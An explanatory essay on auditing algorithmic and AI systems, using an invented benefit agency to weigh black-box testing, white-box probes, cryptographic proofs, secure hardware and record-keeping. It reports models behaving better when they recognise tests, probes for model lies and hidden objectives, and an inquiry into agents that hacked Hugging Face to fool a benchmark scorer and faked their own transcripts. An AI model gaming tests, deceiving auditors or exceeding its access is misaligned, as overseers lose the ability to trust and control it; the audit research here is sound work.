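The researchers' defence has the auditors report in rounds, each with the same number of queries, and compares every auditor's latest counts with its own earlier ones. It doesn't compare auditors with each other, because an honest hospital with unusual patients will differ from the rest. An honest auditor who keeps drawing from the same set of cases should report similar rates each time, while a colluder has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out everyone else's. A report that differs from the auditor's history by *S* standard errors receives a weight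 of 1/(1 + *S*)², so a difference of 3 standard errors gives a weight of one sixteenth.

Biswas and colleagues tested this on a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They ran audits with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 colluders, and counted how often the unfair model passed. For comparison, they also took the median of the auditors' rates.

| True gap between men and women | No defence | Median | Comparison with own history |
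|---|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 15 points | 97% | 46% | 0% |
| 6 points | 100% | 20% | 9% |

Without a defence, a single colluder was always enough to hide the 6-point gap. With the defence, the model with that gap still passed 20% of the audits that had 19 colluders, because the estimate had to move only slightly more than a point for the model to pass.

The colluders in these experiments changed their counts every round to get the best result, which is the behaviour the defence is designed to detect. A colluder who reported the same invented counts every round would be harder to catch. Honest counts vary by chance, so the weighting formula leaves a typical honest report with only about a fifth of its weight. Identical reports would keep more, so this colluder might end up with more influence than an honest auditor. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers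 can evade checks of this kind, but point out that these attackers can no longer adapt to what the others report.

The defence needs only ordinary access to the model. It assumes that the provider will answer the auditors as it answers everyone else, because their questions look like normal use. It would not work against a provider that recognised the auditors' accounts.

### Models that recognise tests

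Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, but a large language model may behave differently in tests without anyone having designed it to. Its training data includes a lot of writing about how people test AI systems, and test questions often look artificial. If the model has learned to associate signs of a test with careful behaviour, it may be more careful in an audit than in use.

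Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, tested whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model's output included a suspicion that it was being tested. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones may recognise tests more often.

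Neither figure measures how often a model's behaviour changed, since a model can mention a test without changing its behaviour and can also change its behaviour without mentioning the test. But a model that behaves better in tests could badly distort an audit even if it recognises only some of them. Suppose the benefit agency uses a language model to summarise claimants' letters. The model leaves out an important fact once in 1,000 letters when it recognises a test, and once in 20 otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's letters as tests, the auditor will measure an error rate of about 1.1%, while real claimants face a rate of 5%. Testing more letters of the same kind would still give a rate of about 1.1%.

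The auditor can make a test harder to recognize by using real letters, with the claimants' details protected, and submitting them through the system that staff use every day. Researchers with white-box access can also look for signs of recognition in a model's activations. The most direct check is to compare a random sample of summaries that staff have already relied on with the original letters. The model produced those summaries in actual use, so the auditor does not have to assume that it behaves the same way in tests and in real work.

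## When does an auditor need to see more than outputs?

AI companies have often argued that auditors do not need to look inside their systems. While lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this claim unsubstantiated and lists five limitations of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, replied on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She says all five points are wrong, but she accepts three of them as true and denies only that those three matter.

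### Five points and five replies

Casper and colleagues object that a system has far too many possible inputs to test, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones are relevant. They may then miss failures that ordinary test cases don't trigger, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a language model past its safeguards. O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she collects all the historical data she can get, from companies or through regulators, and looks at how the system treated real people.

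Casper and colleagues consider evidence from queries that the auditor chooses, whereas O'Neil works from records. Her method is a good way to learn how a system has treated people so far, but it does not resolve the objection about inputs that nobody has submitted.

Black-box auditors also cannot study a system's components separately. If a vendor's product combines a model with a fixed rule that raises the score of any claim without a bank statement, the auditor sees only the final score. O'Neil accepts this limit, but says that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and that whoever repairs the system can find out where. This works if the components stay together. But developers often put a filter around a language model to block harmful requests or answers, and an auditor who sees a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or the filter. If the agency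 later connects the same model to its own software without the filter, the earlier audit could be badly misleading.

The closest thing to a factual dispute is about misleading results. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct only the tested cases. O'Neil says that an auditor doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system *consistently* passes, preferably on many tests. The question is then whether biased reasoning eventually shows up in the outputs, and it may not for a long time. For example, a model that penalizes people for irregular income could show no gap between two nationalities until many members of one lose steady jobs. An auditor applying O'Neil's standard therefore has to test the system repeatedly.

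Both sides agree that black-box explanation methods are often unreliable. Casper and colleagues report that these methods can misidentify which inputs caused a decision, and that a company can exploit them to make a harmful decision look innocent. Language models also tend to explain their answers with reasons that don't match how they reached those answers. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors need white-box access. O'Neil thinks that explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense" and that auditors should test for harm instead. Testing for harm suits a regulator concerned with groups, but it doesn't tell a claimant why her rent money stopped. White-box access might not tell her either, since Casper and colleagues admit that the methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

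A developer who sees only outputs can do little more to repair a model than train it on the examples it got wrong, which may leave the underlying fault in place. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety measures in some language models by training them further on a small number of harmful examples. O'Neil says that fixing problems is an engineer's job, and that an auditor paid to fix them would have a reason to find them, or to find only the fixable ones. That is a good argument for paying different people to do the two jobs, but it doesn't rule out letting an auditor look for causes, as accident investigators do without repairing aircraft.

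### Two meanings of "audit"

Much of this disagreement is about what "audit" means. For O'Neil, an audit is a test of whether a system harms the people it is used on. Casper and colleagues also want an audit to uncover dangers nobody has thought of and to support assurances that certain failures will not happen.

White-box access helps more with that wider task. An auditor can use a model's gradients, which show how a small change in each input would change the output, to search for failures instead of trying inputs at random. An auditor who can train the model further can check whether it still has a harmful ability that its developers tried to remove. Casper and colleagues also describe a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can try many conversations and report that the model did not pander in any of them. With white-box access, the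 auditor could train a classifier to tell from the model's internals whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently, which is stronger evidence than a set of good conversations. The auditor would still have to rule out the possibility that the classifier was poor.

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the necessary minimum and think the need for more depends on the question. For New York City's hiring law, they doubt that an auditor who knows the mix of applicants needs anything stronger, because the law concerns a tool's results, not how it reaches them. An auditor who wants to judge a developer's choices needs more. Around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts weighted "reactions", such as the angry face, five times as heavily as "likes". Its own data scientists found that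 posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the training procedure in 2017 could have asked the company to justify the fivefold weight, which would have been very hard to work out from people's feeds.

Black-box results reliably show how an AI system would behave in practice only if the vendor runs the same system for the auditor and the public. Cen and Alur say the results are guaranteed to be faithful, unlike the answers of human staff, who can misreport their preferences. The Volkswagen case should make an official doubt that guarantee, and Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation as an unsolved problem.

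### Trading access for queries and computing power

Sarah Cen later helped to measure how much access is worth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied three resources:

- *Access.* The probe saw only the model's output, or also the raw score behind it, or also the model's hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.
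- *Data.* The probe learned from more or fewer queries.
- *Computing power.* The probe itself was larger or smaller.

The researchers knew the right answers, so they could mark each probe's work.

In one task, the probe estimated the rate gap between two groups for 1,650 small classifiers that the researchers had trained, each with five inputs. Increasing the number of queries per estimate from 4 to 100 reduced a reasonably large probe's average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

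This agrees with ordinary sampling theory, in which the sample size matters and the model's internals do not. But the experiment covers estimates much less precise than the benefit agency needs. At flag rates of 5% and 7%, an auditor with 50 claims from each group would have a standard error of 4.7 points, and the agency's tolerance is one point. Larger probes also did better, partly because the probe had to learn how to estimate a gap, whereas an auditor can subtract one average from the other.

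### Detecting substituted answers

Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. For this task, the researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who receives one query but returns the model's response to another. The substitute query was a similar input on which the model had made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell these substituted responses from honest ones.

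The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the chance that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen substituted response than to a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Probes given only the model's yes-or-no output had an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries they used, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output then raised it by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With access to all of these, the AUROC was about 0.69, averaged, like the gains, over all amounts of data and computing power. For probes given more than the yes-or-no output, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

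An auditor can still check a system without access to its internals. The probes assessed each response alone, without a record of the system's earlier responses to the same case. The benefit agency has such a record in its live scores, so access to internals is most useful to an outside regulator who has no such record. The simulated developer also cheated in a fairly simple way, by handing over the genuine activations for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect faking several layers of activations to be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test this.

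### Lies and hidden objectives

In the third task, the researchers used the probes to look for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An instruction hidden from the probe told the model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a statement was true. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

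| Transcripts available | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The probes without access to internals did slightly worse than the probes with access to one layer, even with 30 times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor with access to the whole network would have gained little over one with access to only the layer nearest the output. But the pattern varied between models. For Mistral, the smallest of the four, deeper layers continued to help, and additional transcripts could make up for missing layers.

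A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still flag more honest replies than lies when lies are rare. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, the detector could catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. Among 10,000 replies that included 100 lies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies.

More seriously, the probes learned about only one kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues tried them on replies in which a model denied knowing something to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, changed its answer under similar pressure, or claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. At the same rate of false alarms, and again assuming bell-curve distributions, the detector would catch about 15% of lies instead of 90%. On the changed answers, the AUROC for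 two of the models was 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More data often made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access did the same for some kinds. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, which would be missing when a model lies for some other reason.

The comparison may also be unfair to auditors who see only outputs. The probes received the text as a compressed count of its words, and a person who could look up whether the statement was true would have had a large advantage. Goyal and colleagues accept that other methods might do better with the same resources. They also warn that their three tasks do not represent all audits, that two used tiny models, and that the third used benchmark data rather than a realistic setting. Their trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs at each setting, so a typical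 run would do worse. Their ranking of the resources for each task is therefore more useful to an official than the exact figures.

Deeper access also helped in other research on language models, but not always by much. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which Goyal and colleagues cite, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others had teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, but a team that could only send queries did not. The first team had both white-box and outside-the-box access, so the result alone doesn't show which was more useful. Goyal and colleagues also cite Avi Parrack and co-authors, who found that deception detectors with white-box access only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

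These results suggest that what the agency head should ask for depends on her worry. If she is worried about a gap between groups, she should ask the vendor for more claims before she argues about the model's internals. If she thinks the vendor may be substituting answers, she should compare the vendor's answers with her own live scores. If she buys a language model and wants to know whether it will mislead her staff, access to at least one hidden layer would help, but she should ask which kinds of deception the auditor has tested for.

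### Explanations as evidence

A vendor that refuses to open its model might agree to explain each answer. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, calculated how many queries these explanations would save an auditor checking whether changing one feature alone can ever change the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random matched pairs. If the feature changes the decision in one pair out of 100, the auditor needs 299 pairs, as for any other failure that rare.

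A counterfactual explanation is the closest input that would have received the opposite decision. For a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, one such explanation is enough. Suppose the fraud model flags a claim when

3 × (months of missing records) + 4 × (income change in hundreds of pounds) > 50

A claim with 10 months of missing records and an income change of £1,000 has a total of 70. The closest unflagged claim has 7.6 months and £680, which gives exactly 50. Measured in months and hundreds of pounds, the two features have changed by 2.4 and 3.2, a ratio of 3 to 4, which is also the ratio of their weights. The smallest change that reaches the threshold is always proportional to the weights, so a feature with no weight doesn't change. An auditor who fears that the model penalises refugees for missing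 records can therefore tell from a single query that it uses missing records.

Other kinds of explanation can be much less informative. An anchor is a region around an input in which the model gives the same decision all or nearly all of the time. For example, the vendor might truthfully say that the model also flags every claim with proportionally more missing records and a larger income change, which the auditor could have guessed. In the worst case, anchors save no queries, but in tests on census data, more typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half. Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of questions, and used the questions answered along the way as the explanation. For the largest tree they built from credit card data, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing.

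These savings apply to models simple enough that a vendor could probably just disclose them, and Yadav and colleagues do not offer a comparable result for neural networks. Even if an auditor learns that a feature has no weight, the model may still use a proxy for it.

Explanations can mislead if the vendor lies. In the example, the vendor could say that the closest unflagged claim has 10 months of missing records and an income change of £500. That claim is unflagged, but it is further from the original than the true closest one, and it makes missing records look irrelevant. The auditor could expose the lie by resubmitting the original claim with 3 months of missing records instead of 10, which brings the total down to 49. For more complicated models, checking that no closer claim exists can take an impractical amount of computing.

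Checking anchors also takes many samples. An auditor may need about 18,400 to confirm with 95% confidence that a vendor has stated an anchor's reliability to within one percentage point. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who suspects lying should ignore the anchors and test pairs instead. They see no way for the auditor to detect a vendor that takes all its answers and explanations from a different model. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the auditor's queries.

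### The Hugging Face inquiry

An auditor can examine a system closely without taking a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe software that lets an auditor run white-box tests on the developer's servers, and secure rooms where auditors work on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities on similar terms. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses and must avoid conflicts of interest.

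OpenAI allowed an inquiry on its premises in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that it was testing on a computer security benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the investigators' terms.

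| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Staff | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events from June 26 to July 13 |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
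| Main model | No permission to query it |
| OpenAI's infrastructure | No direct access to data, but they could request datasets |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The investigators agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the agents had compromised its security, or how good its own investigation and planned repairs were. A minister deciding whether to keep using OpenAI's products would probably want answers to the questions they left out.

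The investigators were not allowed to query the main model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either, which makes the refusal less suspicious. But the investigators still could not rerun the model under other conditions, and the agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse.

The investigators learned more from the records than they would have from outputs alone. They concluded from the agents' written reasoning and messages that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Someone who saw only the break-in might have assumed that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's answers.

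The investigators depended on OpenAI to choose and supply these records. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked for a fuller set and received 1,196 on the third visit. Until then they had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, meant a stage of the agents' project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. The investigators also checked, by sampling 100 messages and tracing them to their authors, that the new set covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have published a poorer account without knowing it.

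OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their findings, and nothing in the report suggests that they hid anything. But investigators who need the company's goodwill for the next inquiry are in a weaker position than inspectors with a legal right to enter.

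Even the detailed records were not completely reliable. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and the investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they noticed were small experiments, but they could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. This was partly because the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

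## Can records and cryptographic proofs vouch for a system that stays closed?

The investigators who visited OpenAI had to rely on records that the company had selected, some of which its agents had falsified. An official who buys a closed model depends on the vendor in much the same way. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that computer systems should produce evidence that outsiders can check without trusting whoever supplies it.

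Kroll and colleagues aim for what they call procedural regularity, which requires an authority to fix its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, apply the same rule to everyone, and be able to reproduce each decision from the rule and the facts of the case. If the rule involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result may control the draw. They argue that an authority can prove it applied the rule to a person's case even if the rule stays secret. Publishing the rule would not prove this, because someone could read it and still not know whether officials applied it to her.

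### A sealed fraud score

For the fraud score, the scheme would have four steps, which the agency and the vendor would repeat for each quarterly version:

1. *Commit.* Before the new version scores any claims, the vendor makes a cryptographic commitment to it, and the agency publishes the commitment. This is a short code that fixes a file without revealing it, rather like a document in a sealed envelope.
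2. *Audit.* An auditor tests the committed model.
3. *Prove each score.* The vendor returns every score with a proof that the committed model produced it from that claim.
4. *Check.* An oversight body confirms that the proofs are valid and that they all refer to the version the auditor tested.

A vendor can make a commitment with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. If the vendor changes a single weight, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. The vendor also adds a long random number, the opening key, before calculating the code. Otherwise, someone who knew that the secret was a whole-number cut-off from 0 to 100 could calculate all 101 codes and see which one matched. To open the commitment later, the vendor hands over the file and the key, and anyone can recalculate the code.

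With a commitment alone, the vendor could seal up a meaningless file, or lose the key before a court asked for it. The court could assume the worst, but it would still not know how the model had scored anyone. Kroll and colleagues therefore add zero-knowledge proofs. These are mathematical proofs that a statement about hidden data is true, which reveal nothing else about the data. Each claim has three commitments: *A* to the model, *B* to the claim and *C* to the score. The proof shows that

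*A* contains *f*, *B* contains *x*, and *C* contains *f*(*x*)

for some model *f* and claim *x* that the oversight body never sees. The agency already knows the claim and the score, so only the model is hidden from it.

Many such proofs turn the calculation into a claim that two polynomials (expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x*) are equal. The checker compares their values at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false claim has at most a *d*/*p* chance of passing if the point is picked from *p* possibilities. Modern systems make *p* so large that this chance is negligible. The prover uses random numbers to mask the values it reveals, which keeps the model secret.

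The vendor can still replace the model every quarter, but the new version will have a different commitment, so the oversight body will notice if nobody has audited it. Officials can also use an untested version without meaning to deceive anyone. Kroll and colleagues report that American election officials have often replaced certified voting software with updated, uncertified versions because they needed new features or repairs.

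The order of the first two steps matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the provider already knew the test data, a valid proof of good results can be poor evidence of how the model performs on new cases. The auditor should therefore use fresh claims that are independent of the model and its training data.

### Proving that a choice was random

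The agency must also check some unflagged claims at random to measure how much fraud the score misses. A claimant who gets one of these checks may suspect that an official picked her deliberately.

Kroll and colleagues note that some applicants to the American diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 residence visas a year, suspect the government of choosing the winners. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led officials to announce incorrect results. The software appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat the draw to check it. Kroll and colleagues propose that the software calculate all its random numbers from one starting number, called a seed. Officials could form the seed by combining a number they had committed to in advance with one drawn at a public ceremony. They could not steer the result, and an auditor could rerun the draw.

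The benefit agency could choose its 2,000 checks this way, but it would also have to show that it drew them from the right list. Kroll and colleagues admit it is hard to prove that a lottery has no invented entrants, whose places officials could give to anyone they liked. If the agency left a favoured landlord's tenants off its list, the draw would still look fair.

### What a valid proof leaves open

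A vendor can prove that it ran a bad model correctly. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and that software matching an unlawful specification may itself be unlawful. So the agency head still needs the output audit to check accuracy and how the system treats different groups, and also needs legal advice about the rule.

Besides proving that the model produced a given output, the vendor can prove some properties of the model itself, for instance that a score would have been the same if the claimant's sex were changed. Such proofs extend the auditor's matched-pair test to every claim, but a model that uses a proxy for sex would still pass.

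A proof also does not show that the facts in the claim are true. If the agency gave each claimant the opening key to the commitment on her own claim, she could check that the agency had entered what she wrote. The proof would cover only the steps up to the score, so it could not show why an investigator stopped the payment.

The agency cannot add any of this on its own. Kroll and colleagues stress that the designers must build it in from the start, and Godinot and colleagues note that cryptographic audits typically need the provider's active cooperation. The agency head should therefore ask for it before she signs the contract.

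### Proofs of fairness

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company could prove that a secret model treats two groups alike. The direct method is to prove the model's output for every person in a dataset, then calculate the gap between the two groups' rates. On census records of about 45,000 people, this took a laptop 5 seconds for a logistic regression and 40 seconds for a small neural network. At the neural network's speed, a proof for all 200,000 of the agency's yearly claims would take about three minutes.

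The agency can already calculate the gap from its own live scores. A proof would let it convince a parliamentary committee that the figure is correct without showing anyone the claimants' files or the model.

The direct method becomes much slower as networks grow. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 115 days to prove a sample of only 7,600 outputs from a network with 42.5 million parameters (mostly weights). In their own method, the vendor uses no individual outputs. It calculates an upper limit on the rate gap from the weights and a few statistics about the population, such as the difference between the two groups' average incomes, and then proves that it did the calculation correctly. For a network with 47 million parameters, the laptop took 343 seconds to make the proof and 16 seconds to check it, and the proof took up 1.2 gigabytes.

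This limit is too loose for the agency's purpose. A rate gap cannot exceed 1, yet the limit for one small network was 54.79 when its measured gap was 0.007. Another version of the network had a gap nearly 14 times as large, 0.095, but its limit was only slightly higher, at 56.99. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing a model's limit with those of public models of the same design. Because the agency's tolerance is one percentage point, its head should ask for the direct proof instead.

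### Proofs for language models

Language models have billions of parameters, and proving their outputs was still extremely slow in 2025. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days, and calls such methods impractical.

Two systems from 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one from the company MoonMath and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. The table also includes zkLLM, a 2024 system. The time for FlashProve comes from *Maverick* (2026), and the time for zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

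| System | Model size (parameters) | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | The next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents at public prices for graphics chips. If the agency used such a model to summarise 200,000 letters a year, with up to 4,096 tokens for each letter and its summary, the proofs would cost about $12,800. But Sable suits only models with public weights, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. An auditor who has the weights and a suitable chip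 could rerun the model for about a fiftieth of the cost. The proof is more useful to people without such a chip, who can check it in 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

FlashProve keeps the weights secret, so it fits the agency's situation better. It is also more efficient in bulk. At the speed Solberg reports for batches of 24, each 1,024-token text takes about nine seconds. By default, though, a proof covers only one token. An optional check covers a whole reply but applies a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices that language models usually make between likely words, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

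Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. Commercial services use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the service handles at once. In one test, Sable's whole-number version had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The agency could run the whole-number version for its real work, but the auditor would then have to test that version.

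Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, would leave the live model unchanged. The provider records its calculations as the model runs, and afterwards proves that a random sample of them were right to within rounding error. By default, the sample has to catch any reply in which at least half of the calculations are wrong. Song uses 315 samples, this many because a dishonest provider could retry until it got a lucky draw. A provider that skipped slightly less than half of the calculations could still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for each proof. Song demonstrated the method on a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds with fewer samples.

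These are all recent preprints, and the developers measured their own systems. If their figures are right, an agency could already prove every output of a small scoring model, or of a medium-sized language model with public weights. The 115-day estimate for mid-sized networks is probably out of date, given how fast Sable handles far larger ones. Proving every reply from a large closed language model in heavy use is still impractical. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a commercial-style setup needs to process the prompt, so a provider would need many times its present computing power. The provider could more easily prove a small random sample of replies, if someone else chose the sample after the provider had committed to its answers.

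### Audits inside secure hardware

A special chip can replace most of the mathematics. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. The vendor would load its model there, and the auditor would load the test claims. The chip would run the test and release only the agreed result and an attestation, which is a signed statement of which software it ran. The manufacturer controls the signing key.

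The auditor now has to trust the chip's maker instead of the vendor. According to Song, someone could steal the maker's keys, the chip's built-in software could have a flaw, or secrets could leak through side channels, which are clues such as how long a calculation takes. The method also works only on certain chips. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the technology company noze, reports that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises for its H100 chip. That exclusion matters if the chip sits in the vendor's building, where the vendor has plenty of time to attack it unobserved. The agency head could reduce the risk by having the state audit office keep the machine.

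noze also reports that the evidence companies can show an auditor from working systems today is a log. Even that may not exist unless the customer asks for it, since Amazon's Bedrock service does not record customers' exchanges with a model by default.

### Records of the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues propose "reviewability", which needs no cryptography. Organisations would keep records that let a reviewer reconstruct a decision and everything that led to it. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which judges treat a decision as a process that includes the steps before it and its consequences. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want the records to start when an organisation commissions a system and continue through design, training, testing and individual decisions to any later investigation.

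For the fraud score, the agency might keep the following:

| Stage | Records | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Reasons for buying the model, rejected alternatives, minutes on the cut-off of 80 | Whether anyone considered a simpler model |
| Design and testing | Sources of the training data, known gaps, test reports for each version | Whether the vendor had enough data on seasonal workers |
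| Operation | Dates of each version, changes to data feeds | Which version scored a claim |
| Individual decisions | The claim as received, the score, the files opened, the investigator's reasons | What the investigator checked |
| Consequences | Appeals, corrections, repeated complaints | Whether the agency fixed a fault for everyone it affected |

Most of these records would be useless for working out how the model calculates its outputs, but Cobbe and colleagues think people care more about a system's purpose and results. They also object to making claimants study the model to defend themselves. A court, regulator or audit office can use the records on claimants' behalf.

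The agency would have to secure its rights to these records in the contract. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies and was refused because the system was another company's protected intellectual property. They also warn against keeping or handing over everything. An agency that sends a committee two million lines of log has hidden the important ones, even if unintentionally. The committee might need five pages on the purchase and the error rates, while a court hearing one claimant's case needs that claimant's file.

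Whoever keeps the records can falsify them. The agency can make later changes detectable by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each day's log, which costs almost nothing. This doesn't expose entries that were false when written, so a reviewer should still compare the log with outside evidence, such as the claimant's copies of her letters.

### One stopped payment

Suppose a claimant's rent money stops in May after the system gives her a score of 91. Three different faults could be responsible.

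| Fault | What the proof would show | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor had secretly replaced the audited version | No valid proof for the audited version | Possibly nothing, if the vendor's log still named that version |
| The agency's software had counted one payslip twice | A valid proof | One payslip in the file, but double the income in the data sent to the vendor |
| The investigator had stopped the payment without reading the file | A valid proof | A score at 10:02, a stopped payment at 10:03, and nobody opening the file |

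The second and third faults can occur without dishonesty and with an ordinary model, so an agency that can afford only one remedy should probably begin with the records. It can then guard against the first fault at fairly low cost by requiring the vendor to deposit a copy of every version with the state audit office. If the claimant complains, the office can run her claim through the audited version and check whether it returns 91. If the vendor refuses to let the office hold its model, the agency head can ask for the cryptographic proof instead, and the vendor's wish for secrecy would be a weak reason to refuse that too.

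## What checks do official rules ask for, and who may carry them out?

Official guidance tells British civil servants and American bankers to get evidence that a model suits its purpose before they rely on it. Some of that evidence should come from people who did not build the model. Neither country's guidance requires them to have a full explanation of how the model works before using it. Lawmakers have only recently begun to decide who may audit the companies that build the most powerful AI systems and who should pay for the audits.

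### Four roles in British government

The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is the British government's guide to checking its own analysis, whether that is a spreadsheet or a machine learning model. The first edition appeared in 2015, after a review of government models by Sir Nicholas Macpherson. The second adds advice on black boxes, a term that in the book includes proprietary models. It divides the work among four roles:

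- The *commissioner* asks for the analysis, sets the requirements and accepts the result as fit for purpose.
- The *analyst* designs the analysis, carries it out and tests it.
- The *assurer* reviews the analyst's tests, adds others where needed, and tells the approver whether the work is sound.
- The *approver* examines this evidence and confirms that the checks were adequate.

A team can fill any of these roles, but one person must be accountable for each. On a small job one person may hold several roles, though nobody may be both analyst and assurer.

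In the invented benefit agency, the vendor's engineers are the analysts, and the agency head is the commissioner and perhaps also the approver. The vendor's test report covers only the analysts' own testing, so she still needs an assurer. An outside contractor can supply the analyst, the assurer and the approver, so the vendor could in principle check and approve its own model if it used different staff for each job. The department that ordered the work would remain accountable for it.

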